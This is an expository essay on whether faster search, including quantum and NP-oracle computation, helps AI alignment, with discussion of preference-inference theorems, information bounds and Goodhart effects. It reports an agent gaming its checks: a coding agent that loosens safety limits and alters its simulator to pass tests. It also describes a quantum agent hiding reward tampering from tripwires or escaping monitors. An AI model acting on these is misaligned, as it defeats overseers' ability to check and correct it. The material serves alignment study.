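*Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) proved that a quantum search needs about √N calls to C if C is a black box, meaning that the search can call C on any candidates but can't use any information about how C works.

The proof starts with a version of C that marks nothing. A search method makes T calls to it, and each call spreads a total weight of one over the N candidates, where a candidate's weight is its squared amplitude. The weights add up to T over all the calls, so at least one candidate receives no more than T/N in total. If C is then changed to mark only that candidate, the change can affect the search only through the candidate's amplitude, which is about 1/√N per call if the weight is evenly spread. Over T calls, the final state therefore moves by at most about T/√N. If T is much smaller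 than √N, the result is almost the same as when nothing was marked, and the method will nearly always miss the marked candidate.

Zalka later showed that Grover's algorithm is exactly optimal, and that it gains less from extra machines than ordinary search does. A million ordinary computers can split a search and finish it a million times sooner than one could, but a million quantum computers finish only a thousand times sooner than one, because the time each needs shrinks only with the square root of its share of the search.

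The proof doesn't cover methods that look inside C and exploit its structure. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring numbers exploits structure and is vastly faster than any known method for ordinary computers. But the survey *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008) states that there is "little hope and no indication whatsoever" that hard search problems in general have enough structure for a similar speed-up.

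### A faster search still needs an objective

Grover assumes that the computer can evaluate C for any candidate in a single step. For the search to return a plan that people would really value, C has to be a program that gives 1 for such plans and 0 for the rest, and writing that program is the specification problem. If a hospital manager can write only "overtime cost below £7,000", a faster search will still return rota F, with its eleven nights in a row, in less time.

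Most objectives give scores instead of a yes or no. Dürr and Høyer (1996), in *A quantum algorithm for finding the minimum*, adapted Grover's method to such objectives. Their algorithm picks a random candidate, marks every candidate that scores better, and uses a Grover-style search to find one of those. It then repeats the process from the new candidate. With N candidates, it finds the best one at least half the time within 22.5√N + 1.4(log₂N)² steps. It works whether the best score is the highest or the lowest. *Quantum algorithms for optimizers* (2024) gives a modern version that takes two inputs, the number of evaluations allowed and a quantum circuit that computes the objective.

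The formula implies that T evaluations give at least an even chance of finding the best of roughly T²/506 candidates. This table compares that with blind drawing and gives the search power in bits.

| Evaluations | Blind drawing finds the best of | Quantum search finds the best of about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1,000 (10 bits) | 1,400 (10 bits) |
| 1 million | 1 million (20 bits) | 2 billion (31 bits) |
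| 1 billion | 1 billion (30 bits) | 2 million billion (51 bits) |

For large budgets, a quantum computer comes fairly close to doubling the bits of search power, whatever the objective is. If the objective is a poor proxy, the computer finds bad candidates that score highly with far fewer evaluations. For example, Armstrong thought a search would need a trillion random worlds, which a quantum computer could search with about 22.5 million evaluations.

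*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes Marvin Minsky's extreme example of an AI that turns the whole planet into computers to maximize its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture. The AI may correctly predict that people would hate this and still do it.

The search for a model of a person's values would benefit more clearly, because a computer can calculate how well each candidate fits the data. Christiano's construction, for example, uses brute force to search for a program that explains a person's brain recordings, and quantum search speeds up this kind of problem. The search would still be hopeless for programs of any realistic length, because quantum search only reduces the number of steps to roughly its square root. For a program of a million bits, that means about 2^500,000 steps instead of 2^1,000,000.

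### Human raters can't be consulted in superposition

A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm can't search directly for the answers people like best with the people themselves as the objective. Grover writes that the marking step must leave no trace of which candidate it examined, because otherwise the amplitudes can't combine. Bennett and colleagues explain that stray information left behind by any part of the program causes the same problem. Human raters would leave such a trace because they remember the answers they read.

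Research on quantum learning faces this problem too. *Quantum exploration algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2020) studies how to find the option with the highest average reward, and uses a system that recommends items to users as one example. The paper calls access to the options in superposition "a necessary feature for quantum speedup", but users respond to one recommendation at a time. *Framework for learning agents in quantum environments* (2015) shows that an environment's ordinary responses break the superposition of the agent's actions, unless somebody has built the environment to behave like a quantum function.

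A program doesn't have this limitation. Bennett and colleagues note that a computer can run any deterministic program reversibly, so that only the input and the answer remain. A quantum search could use a reward model, or even a faithful simulation of a person if one existed. Quantum computing would reduce the computation needed to search against a model of human approval, but not the work of collecting that approval from people. Developers could then search much harder against the same proxy with a fixed amount of feedback. Experiments have measured how this affects quality.

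### Sevilla and Moreno on quantum computing and alignment

Sevilla and Moreno (2019) give the fullest treatment of quantum computing and alignment in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, which they describe as exploratory. They reduce quantum computing to three heuristics. The first, "quantum speedup", is that quantum computers are at most exponentially faster than ordinary ones, and usually only quadratically faster, as with Grover's search algorithm. The second, "quantum obfuscation", is that nobody can efficiently read a quantum computer's state while it is running, because measuring the state disturbs it and copying it is impossible. The third, "quantum isolation", is that a quantum computer can't interact with the outside world without losing at least part of its superposition.

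Sevilla and Moreno conclude that quantum computing adds computing power but probably no new ideas for alignment. They argue that a research problem, like chess, usually needs a precise statement before anyone can find a solution and make it efficient. Quantum computing has helped with problems that people had already stated precisely, but they know of no case in which it helped anyone write the precise statement. Since alignment as a whole has no agreed formal statement, they expect quantum computers to help only later, by making safe methods practical. They also warn that the extra power could make opaque designs found by raw search more attractive.

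This reasoning is sound for objectives that someone has to write down, but it is less convincing for value learning, where extra computing power might improve a model of human values before anyone has formally defined them.

Sevilla and Moreno distinguish designing an agent to have good incentives from monitoring it while it runs. They think researchers who work on incentives can ignore quantum hardware, because a design that is safe only while the agent lacks computing power isn't really safe. The four possible exceptions they list all involve monitoring.

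A tripwire raises an alarm if an agent tries to tamper with its reward. A quantum agent could hide from a tripwire that reads its internal state. An ordinary agent might hide by encrypting its state, but doing so for no apparent reason would look suspicious, whereas a quantum agent could have hidden information simply because it was using the speed-up. Sevilla and Moreno suggest putting a tripwire inside the quantum computation, as an extra bit that flags tampering in any branch.

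Adversarial blinding keeps an agent from learning how its reward is calculated. An overseer with a quantum computer could generate the reward from a distribution that an agent with only ordinary computers can't compute efficiently. In informed oversight, the same advantage might let the overseer finish, in a reasonable time, checks that would take the agent exponentially long. Both ideas depend on keeping quantum computers away from the agent, and Sevilla and Moreno aren't sure anyone could do this reliably.

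The remaining case is detecting side effects. An agent that acts on the outside world partly destroys its own superposition, so in principle an overseer could look for the damage. However, part of the state may look classical for harmless reasons, and measuring it causes the same damage. A quantum computer also doesn't naturally contain an agent, since one willing to lose some of its superposition can still escape.

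Readers mostly accepted the conclusion but disagreed about what matters. One expected quantum annealing, a different way of optimising, to be the important application, and thought researchers should work out how machine learning would change if it became much faster on small problems. Someone replied that annealing is close enough to extensions of Grover's method that they would be surprised by any difference. Another reader suggested that knowing about quantum computing might help predict which AI designs will dominate, and so which alignment research to prioritise. Someone answered that this would be worth much effort only if quantum computers were likely to arrive before transformative AI and be central to it.

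### Where the hardware stands

Even the quadratic gain may be hard to get in practice. Quantum states are fragile, so a large machine has to correct errors constantly, which slows every operation. The earlier estimate of a quarter of an hour for 2^80 candidates assumed a billion calls a second. At ten thousand calls a second, the search would take nearly three years. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020) makes assumptions that favour the quantum computer and still concludes that "the prospects look poor" for quadratic speed-ups with the error correction then available. The outlook is much better for quartic speed-ups, which would cut N steps to the fourth root of N.

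*Towards Noise-Resilient Quantum Multi-Armed and Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) explains that a quantum computer can, in theory, estimate an option's average reward to within an error of ε using about 1/ε calls, compared with about 1/ε² ordinary samples. But the standard method assumes noise-free calls, which today's devices generally can't provide.

Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, expect future advanced AI systems to use quantum computers, partly to solve mathematical problems that ordinary machines can't. Orzel (2025), in *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*, thinks the quantum computing and AI of 2025 have basically nothing to do with each other. Even if Spiropulu and Neven are right that quantum computers will make AI systems more capable, somebody would still have to give those systems an objective.

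### If every checkable problem were easy

A much stronger speed-up would come from a machine that could quickly solve every problem whose answers are quick to check. Computer scientists call this class of problems NP. A typical example is drawing up a rota under thousands of rules. A computer can easily check a finished rota against the rules, but finding one that satisfies them all may take impossibly long.

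In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson surveys proposals for building such a machine and doubts that any would work. One proposal relies on soap films stretched between pegs, which supposedly settle into the shortest network connecting the pegs. Finding that network is hard in general. When Aaronson tried this with glass plates and soapy water, the films usually settled into the best network with three or four pegs, but often got stuck in worse ones with more. Adding processors wouldn't be enough either, since even 10^20 of them would add only about 66 bits of search power to blind drawing, which is very little for a problem with hundreds of thousands of yes-or-no variables.

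One "foolproof" method on his list is to guess an answer at random and kill yourself if it is wrong, so that if you see any answer, it is correct. The Outcome Pump works similarly, but resets time instead of killing the user. It could solve any problem whose answers can be checked quickly, provided the right answer wasn't too improbable for the device. The man whose mother was in the burning building had such a machine, but he lacked a check that would distinguish a rescue from an explosion.

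Aaronson points out that the machine could find the smallest circuit that reproduces a given set of data, such as stock prices or the works of Shakespeare. Each candidate circuit is easy to check by running it and comparing its output with the data. Because a short description often captures the pattern behind the data, he thinks someone might use the circuit to write Shakespeare's 38th play. To search for a value model, the machine could compress a record of millions of moral judgements in the same way. This would also avoid a difficulty in Christiano's construction, because a program that has to simulate a whole universe before answering would be too slow to pass the check.

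This is probably the best case for speed. Faster search would very likely produce an excellent predictor of what people say, although the predictor would also reproduce the respondents' bias towards high-status people. Someone would still have to decide which of the predicted judgements a machine should act on, and no quick check could settle that.

For design search, the machine would mainly be useful for finding proofs. In 1956 Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann that a fast method for finding proofs would have "consequences of the greatest magnitude", because machines could do mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. A formal proof is easy to check line by line, so a machine that solves every checkable problem can find any proof of reasonable length. Given a precise definition of an aligned design, the machine could search for a design and a proof that it meets the definition. It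 couldn't supply the definition, because there is no formal check for whether a definition captures what people mean. Whether people can check alignment research more easily than they can produce it is a separate practical question.

Even if hard problems stay hard, an AI that finds only moderately good solutions could do serious damage with a bad objective. Some people argue that the difficulty of these problems would prevent any AI from being clever enough to take over the world. Turner answers with a deliberately silly version of this argument, in which Hitler could never have conquered the world because planning his supply lines would have been NP-hard. People achieve a great deal with imperfect solutions, and a powerful AI could too.

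### Rice's theorem

No computer, however fast, can answer every question. Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It concerns behaviour if it depends on what the program computes and not on how the code is written.

Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program will ever print a rota with more than four night shifts in a row. For any program P, we could write a program Q that runs P without printing anything and then prints a rota that breaks this rule. Q breaks the rule exactly when P eventually stops, so running the checker on Q would tell us whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

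The same argument applies to any definition of alignment in terms of what a program does. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) and other papers discuss this consequence. A quantum computer doesn't help, because an ordinary computer can compute everything it can, only more slowly. The hypercomputer in Arbital's thought experiment could tell whether P stops, but its users would still have to say which behaviour they wanted.

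The theorem applies to checkers that must judge every program, but designers can restrict themselves to programs that they have built to be provable. Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle a checker could follow a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. This is rarely practical, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 possible states.

For example, a hospital could let a complicated, poorly understood search propose a rota within a fixed time limit. A short, separate piece of code would then print the proposal only if nobody works more than four night shifts in a row. Otherwise it would print an old rota that meets this rule. Provided the search can't bypass this code, a short proof shows that the whole program obeys the rule, however the search works.

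*The Alignment Trap* (2025) is much gloomier. It argues that no AI system can count as safety-critical in the engineering sense, because engineers would have to list every way it could fail. But the hospital's guard doesn't need such a list, because it tests the rota itself and so catches a bad one whatever caused it. The paper does mention limiting AI systems to a level at which people can still verify them, which would make them somewhat less capable.

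A guard that checks a nursing rota works because its rule, "no more than four nights in a row", is easy to state. To get the same assurance for a system that is supposed to do what people value, designers would have to define what people value as a property of the system's output, and model that output's effects on the world. A proof that the printed rota follows the rule can't show whether the nurses will swap shifts afterwards, or whether four nights are too many for someone with a new baby.

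## How much information about human values a search needs

A rule about night shifts can be written in a line of code, but most of what people value can't. Value-model search would work out the rest from data, but making it faster wouldn't remove two difficulties. Data on behaviour don't show which behaviour was a mistake, and computation can't add information about people's values that its inputs lack.

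### Separating what people want from their mistakes

Christiano isolates the first difficulty by assuming unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He calls this the easy goal inference problem, and he thinks it remains wide open.

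A machine that only had to imitate the person would need nothing beyond the table. If a hospital's computer had such a table for the manager who draws up the rotas, it could produce exactly the rota she would have produced, including the double bookings she misses when she is tired. To improve on her rotas, it would need a way to distinguish mistakes like the double bookings from habits that are not mistakes, such as giving parents the school holidays off, because the table records both in the same way. Christiano therefore says that the model of a person's errors "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair", because it determines which behaviour the machine keeps or discards.

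A search normally selects the more accurate model, but accuracy can't distinguish a model that treats the school holidays as a slip from one that treats them as kindness, because both predict the same rotas. Christiano doubts that a description of human imperfections would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He doesn't expect a principled shortcut either. If someone did find a principled answer to what the human brain optimises, he thinks it would most likely be something like "reproductive success", which nobody wants a machine to pursue on their behalf.

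He makes an exception for narrow domains. People drive from one place to another more or less rationally, and it is close enough to the truth to assume they act somewhat randomly but tend to choose better actions. He doesn't expect this assumption to work for designing a city or running a company.

### Four explanations of one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalize this difficulty as a theorem. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality, habits and biases. They assume the machine already knows the person's behaviour perfectly and ask which pairs of planner and reward function would produce it.

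Suppose a manager asks a nurse every Friday to work an extra night, and the nurse always says yes.

| Explanation | How she chooses | Reward for working | Reward for going home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capable | Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Perverse | Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | Says yes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Reluctant | Takes the highest reward, but can't refuse her manager in person | 0 | 1 |

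All four explanations predict that she says yes. A scheduling program that maximised her reward would book more nights under the capable explanation and none under the perverse or reluctant ones. Under the indifferent explanation, it could do anything. Her friends would probably say she is reluctant.

Watching her for longer doesn't show which explanation is right. If she refuses whenever her son is ill, going home in that situation has a reward of 1 under the capable explanation and −1 under the perverse one, while the indifferent one adds a line to its list of what she does. The same method works for any behaviour. If whatever the person does in each situation has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0, a planner that takes the highest reward reproduces the behaviour exactly. So does a planner that takes the lowest reward, if the sign of every reward is reversed. A planner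 that ignores rewards fits every reward function, so behaviour alone can't rule out any account of what the person wants. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, which they compare to Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without further assumptions.

Inverse reinforcement learning has other, milder ambiguities. Behavior doesn't reveal the scale of the rewards, but doubling every reward changes no decision. Some reward functions lead to the same behavior in one environment, but a machine can tell them apart by watching a perfectly rational person in many environments. That doesn't work when the person might be making mistakes in all of them.

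Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour. If the nurse's rewards can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the worst loss on one Friday is 2, which happens when the program picks an option worth −1 over one worth 1. The program could keep its expected loss to at most 1 by tossing a coin, but it cannot guarantee less.

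### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and this preference is enough to avoid the conclusions of many theorems of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann, who measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, show that it doesn't help here.

Suppose the shortest program for the nurse's behaviour is L bits long. No planner-reward pair that fits her behaviour can be much shorter than L, because adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns a program for the pair into a program for her behaviour. The capable, perverse and indifferent pairs are only slightly longer than L, because each can be built by adding a few lines to the program for her behaviour. All three are therefore about as simple as any explanation of her behaviour can be.

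The reluctant pair has to reproduce the same behaviour and also specify which parts of it come from the nurse's wishes and which from her inability to refuse. If that takes 1,000 extra bits, a search that halves a program's weight for every additional bit, as Solomonoff induction does, would put the odds against the reluctant pair at about 2^1,000 to 1. More computing power would speed up the search without changing those odds.

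Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the three crude pairs are nearly as simple as possible, provided the programming language can express operations such as "take the highest" briefly. (In a contrived language, a single symbol could stand for the right pair.) They only conjecture that a reasonable pair is much more complex, and they argue for this from psychology. A reasonable pair would have to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

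People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People disagreed about what is rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair would have to take a position on such questions, and taking one would probably add information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

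I think the conjecture is probably true, but even if it's false, a reasonable pair still has an opposite that reverses every reward and is about equally simple. A preference for simplicity would make the choice between helping the nurse and thwarting her depend on a few bits, and a different programming language could reverse that choice.

### Supplying the missing assumptions

People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them, together with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

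Researchers have tried writing such assumptions by hand. A common one, noisy rationality, is that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. If the nurse said yes on nine Fridays out of ten, this assumption would put the value of working about 2.2 units above the value of going home, since the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. If she would rather go home and said yes only because she can't refuse, the machine would wrongly infer that she prefers working, and observing more Fridays would make it more confident in that error.

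Other models describe particular errors. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues assume that people alternate between planning and acting instead of planning everything in advance. This lets their system infer a goal even from a failed attempt. It might infer that a nurse who walked to the wrong storeroom is looking for a drip stand. It wouldn't explain the Friday shifts, because limited planning isn't the cause of her trouble there.

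Asking her what she wants helps only if the machine assumes that people's statements are some guide to their wishes. Christiano's table already contains her answer to every question, and without that assumption, "I'd rather be at home" can be just one more action with a low reward under the perverse explanation. Most people would accept the assumption, and it could well be more useful than a long catalogue of biases. It still needs care, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of the questions affects what people report about their own values.

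Their result therefore rules out value-model search that uses only behaviour and a preference for simplicity. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites it for that reason before turning to imperfect objectives. The result doesn't show how much information a designer has to add. The missing assumptions might be short, and language models may already have learned them from human writing.

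### A lower bound in bits

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much information about people's values an objective must contain to be safe. In their model, a designer's true values give every outcome a score from −1 to 1. The designer gives an agent a proxy objective, which also scores outcomes, and can't change it later. The agent learns exactly how its environment works and then does whatever gets the highest expected proxy score.

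One way to measure a proxy for human values is by its mutual information with the true values, which is the number of bits of uncertainty about those values that the proxy removes. Computation can't increase this number. If the designer sends a message of k bits and a machine builds the proxy from that message alone, the proxy contains at most k bits of information about the true values, however long the machine runs.

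Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe using two values. The contemporary value is the expected true value of the best uninformed behaviour. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best expected true value from maximising an uninformed objective, and they expect it to be near zero. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective does far more damage than the untrained one, because it may rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. The designer sets a safety threshold between the two values, and a result below it counts as catastrophic, even if nobody dies.

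The paper gives the example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and whose objective is based on the number of outages and on simulation tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but the paper argues that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

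Theorem 1 gives the minimum information for a safe proxy. Call the safety threshold t and the baseline b. The baseline is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true value that results from maximising the best uninformed objective. Attainability, a, is the chance that a capable agent aiming for one particular outcome could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might be in. The theorem uses the highest attainability of any outcome. The proxy then needs at least this many bits:

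(1/a) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

The expression in square brackets, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far t is from b. With a threshold t of 0.5 and a baseline b of 0.01, it is about 2.33 bits. If the attainability is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits.

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with an example. Suppose 1% of outcomes are good, with a value of 1, and the rest are worth nothing. All the outcomes are sorted at random into a million lists. The environment allows only the outcomes on one list, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent learns which list it is and takes the outcome on it with the highest proxy score. If the proxy contains no information about the true values, this outcome is good 1% of the time. Raising that to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information about the true values for each list. Information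 about one list doesn't help with any other, so a million lists take at least 2.33 million bits.

### How large is "prohibitive"?

That is about 290 kilobytes, much less than a typical phone photo. To collect it from people, the designer would need at least 2.33 million choices between two outcomes, because each choice supplies at most one bit. At 30 seconds each, the choices would take roughly 19,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person, which a company could easily pay for.

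Marklund and colleagues nevertheless consider the amount of information prohibitive. In the coding example, an outcome is the entire record of future prompts, data and logs, and they suppose specifying one might take terabytes. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would need a contingency plan with perhaps millions or billions of records.

The formula doesn't include the length of an outcome's description. If one outcome in a hundred is good, picking out a good one takes about 6.6 bits, even if writing it out would take terabytes. It would take a terabyte per outcome only if good outcomes were about as rare as one in 2^(8 trillion). The table shows the formula's results for a threshold of 0.5.

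| Baseline | Attainability | Minimum information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a trillion | 290 gigabytes |
| 1 in 2^(8 trillion) | 1 in a million | 500,000 terabytes |

The baseline has little effect unless it is extremely small, because it enters through a logarithm. Making attainability a thousand times smaller, however, makes the requirement a thousand times larger. Marklund and colleagues could reply that numbers that small are realistic, since almost no random arrangement of atoms contains a living person, and the chance of getting one exact sequence of logs is surely below one in a trillion. I think that is right for outcomes described in full detail, but people don't evaluate outcomes one at a time in that much detail.

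And this is only a lower bound, so a proxy with 2.33 million bits of information about people's values could still be unsafe.

### When similar outcomes have similar value

Theorem 1 assumes that the true value of one outcome can't be used to infer the value of any other. This holds even for two records of the energy grid that differ by one keystroke. Under this assumption, the designer can do no better than provide a long list of outcomes and their values.

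A designer could never finish judging every possible rota separately. With 20 nurses and 28 nights, there are 2^560 possible rotas, because each nurse is either on or off duty each night. A one-sentence rule against working more than four nights in a row applies to all of them.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and address part of it in Theorem 2. They divide the outcomes into known groups whose members all have the same value, while the values of different groups are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that attainability now applies to a whole group, which an agent attains by bringing about any outcome in it. Large groups could therefore greatly reduce the information required.

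They argue that the requirement wouldn't fall much in practice. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, the group is no easier to attain than a single outcome. But suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about 63%, and with the earlier threshold and baseline, the requirement drops from 2.33 million bits to 3.7 bits.

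The conclusion depends heavily on whether similar outcomes become impossible together. Sometimes they do, as when a flu outbreak leaves too few nurses for any decent rota. If only one nurse is ill, though, the manager can probably find another rota that is about as good. The paper leaves other kinds of generalisation to future work. If values consist mostly of general rules, the relevant quantity is the length of the shortest adequate set of rules. Yudkowsky thought this set would be long, but Marklund and colleagues' theorems don't measure its length.

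### Asking after the agent has learned about the world

The designer in Theorem 1 has to plan for every environment because the objective is fixed before the agent learns which environment it is in. Suppose instead that, in the example with a million lists, the agent consults the designer after finding out which list applies. The designer then needs to supply information about only that list, so the minimum drops from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits.

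Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective while the agent is in use, but they have no theorem about how well this would work. The designer could give feedback while watching the agent act, or the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The agent might also learn about the designer's wishes directly from the environment.

This seems more promising to me than trying to write a complete objective in advance. But it requires people to judge the outcomes the agent shows them, so Armstrong's warnings about siren worlds and leading questions apply too.

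### Limited optimisation of a poor objective

Even a very uninformative proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this result, their Theorem 3, Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies. It then multiplies each policy's probability by e^(λs), where s is the policy's expected proxy score and λ is the optimisation pressure, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. When λ is zero the probabilities stay the same, and as λ grows they concentrate on the policies with the highest scores.

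The theorem covers any information limit above zero. If some of the starting policies are sometimes better than others, there is a proxy within the limit and a level of pressure above zero that together beat the contemporary value.

The proof uses a proxy equal to a small fraction of the true value plus random noise. For example, suppose the agent is equally likely to choose either of two rotas, with true values of 0.6 and 0.4. Each proxy score is a tenth of the true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the worse rota often scores higher. The noise is equally likely to favour either rota, but the tenth of the true value always favours the better one, so a little pressure raises the expected true value. The true values have a variance of 0.01, so the expected true value initially rises at a rate of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per unit of λ.

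Searching harder can do little harm when the only options are two acceptable rotas. But if there are countless policies, and a few lead to strange outcomes that score very high on the proxy for human values, a strong search will find those few. Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, the result is catastrophic unless the proxy contains enough information about human values.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the gain or the point at which to stop, so it is hard to use as a safety rule. It does show how a search can help at first and do harm later, even if the objective stays the same. Someone with a faster computer and the same poor proxy might get a better result by leaving most of the computer's power unused.

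### How much communication agreement takes

If people supply their values through questions and answers, the length of the conversation matters. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how much humans and AI agents must communicate before they agree, even if all are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

In his model, N agents, some of them human, exchange messages about M objectives until they agree on each one to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. He proves that, for some objectives and some prior beliefs, reaching agreement takes on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. He also proves an upper bound on the communication required, so agreement is possible in his model.

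The lower bound leaves out a constant factor. If that factor is 1 and logarithms are base two, one person and one machine need about 27,000 bits, or a little over 3 kilobytes, to agree on 1,000 objectives to within 0.01. A thousand participants need about 830 megabytes, and eight billion need around 50 billion terabytes, or more than 6 terabytes each. By this measure, consulting one person takes little communication, but getting everyone on Earth to agree is infeasible. Faster computers don't reduce the amount of communication needed in either case.

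These figures come from the worst case. The theorem shows that some objectives and prior beliefs are difficult, but human values might be easier because people have a lot in common. A hospital can also consult a committee instead of every nurse. Agreement doesn't guarantee a good objective, however, since the manager and the computer could quickly agree to minimise overtime costs.

The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), concludes that once there are enough agents or objectives, "no amount of computational power or rationality" can avoid the overhead. It also considers agents with limited computing power that learn from a finite number of samples. If the space of possible situations is large, the samples will include too few of the rare situations in which a mistake is very harmful, and Nayebi calls reward hacking "globally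 inevitable" under those conditions. He recommends concentrating human oversight on the situations that matter most for safety. For example, a hospital manager who has time to check only fifty rotas would check weeks when several nurses are ill rather than fifty random weeks.

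## What theorems say about maximising an imperfect objective

Anyone who writes an objective for a plan search gets something wrong, but a stronger search isn't always harmful when the objective is flawed. Suppose a hospital's computer gives each rota a score equal to its true value plus an error. Across all the rotas, the true values and the errors each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error in a rota's score is independent of how good the rota is.

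If the computer picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 random rotas, the winner's score averages about 4.6, but half of that is luck, so its true value averages about 2.3. With a million rotas, the winner's score averages about 6.9 and its true value about 3.4. A perfect objective would have found rotas with true values of about 3.2 from 1,000 and 4.9 from a million. A manager who believes the scores will be disappointed, but the extra search still produces a better rota.

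### When large errors are less rare

This result depends on large errors being extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution. A very high score usually belongs to a good rota that also had a lucky error if the errors are normal, but to an ordinary rota with one enormous error if they are heavy-tailed.

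The table gives the winner's average true value. The errors in the last column have the same variance as the normal ones but follow a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

| Rotas drawn | Perfect objective | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.65 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

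With heavy-tailed errors, more search helps at first and then does harm, until the winning rota is hardly better than a random one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.) They consider an agent that accepts any option scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises without limit, expected true value falls back to the average if the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail. It keeps growing if the errors are light-tailed enough and true value has no upper limit. So Armstrong's remedy of settling for a good enough option also fails under heavy-tailed errors if the threshold is high enough.

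Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty doesn't guarantee protection when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A model can behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally give an answer that the reward model hugely overrates. Suppose the starting model's chance of giving an answer with an error above x is 1/x³. A trained model that gives an answer with an error above 1,000 once in a hundred times raises its average reward by about 10 or more, at a divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead gives an answer with an error above a million once in 100,000 times, the average reward still rises by about 10 or more, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. The true value of the answers need not improve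 in either case.

The proof shows that such a model exists, but training might not find it. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase the reward and the divergence together. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded, light-tailed true value, gradually removing the penalty raises true value without limit.

To find out which case is realistic, they examined how two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, scored tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. If a language model produced the best of these texts 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13 nats. This is decent evidence about those two models, although the search covered only a tiny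 part of the possible texts.

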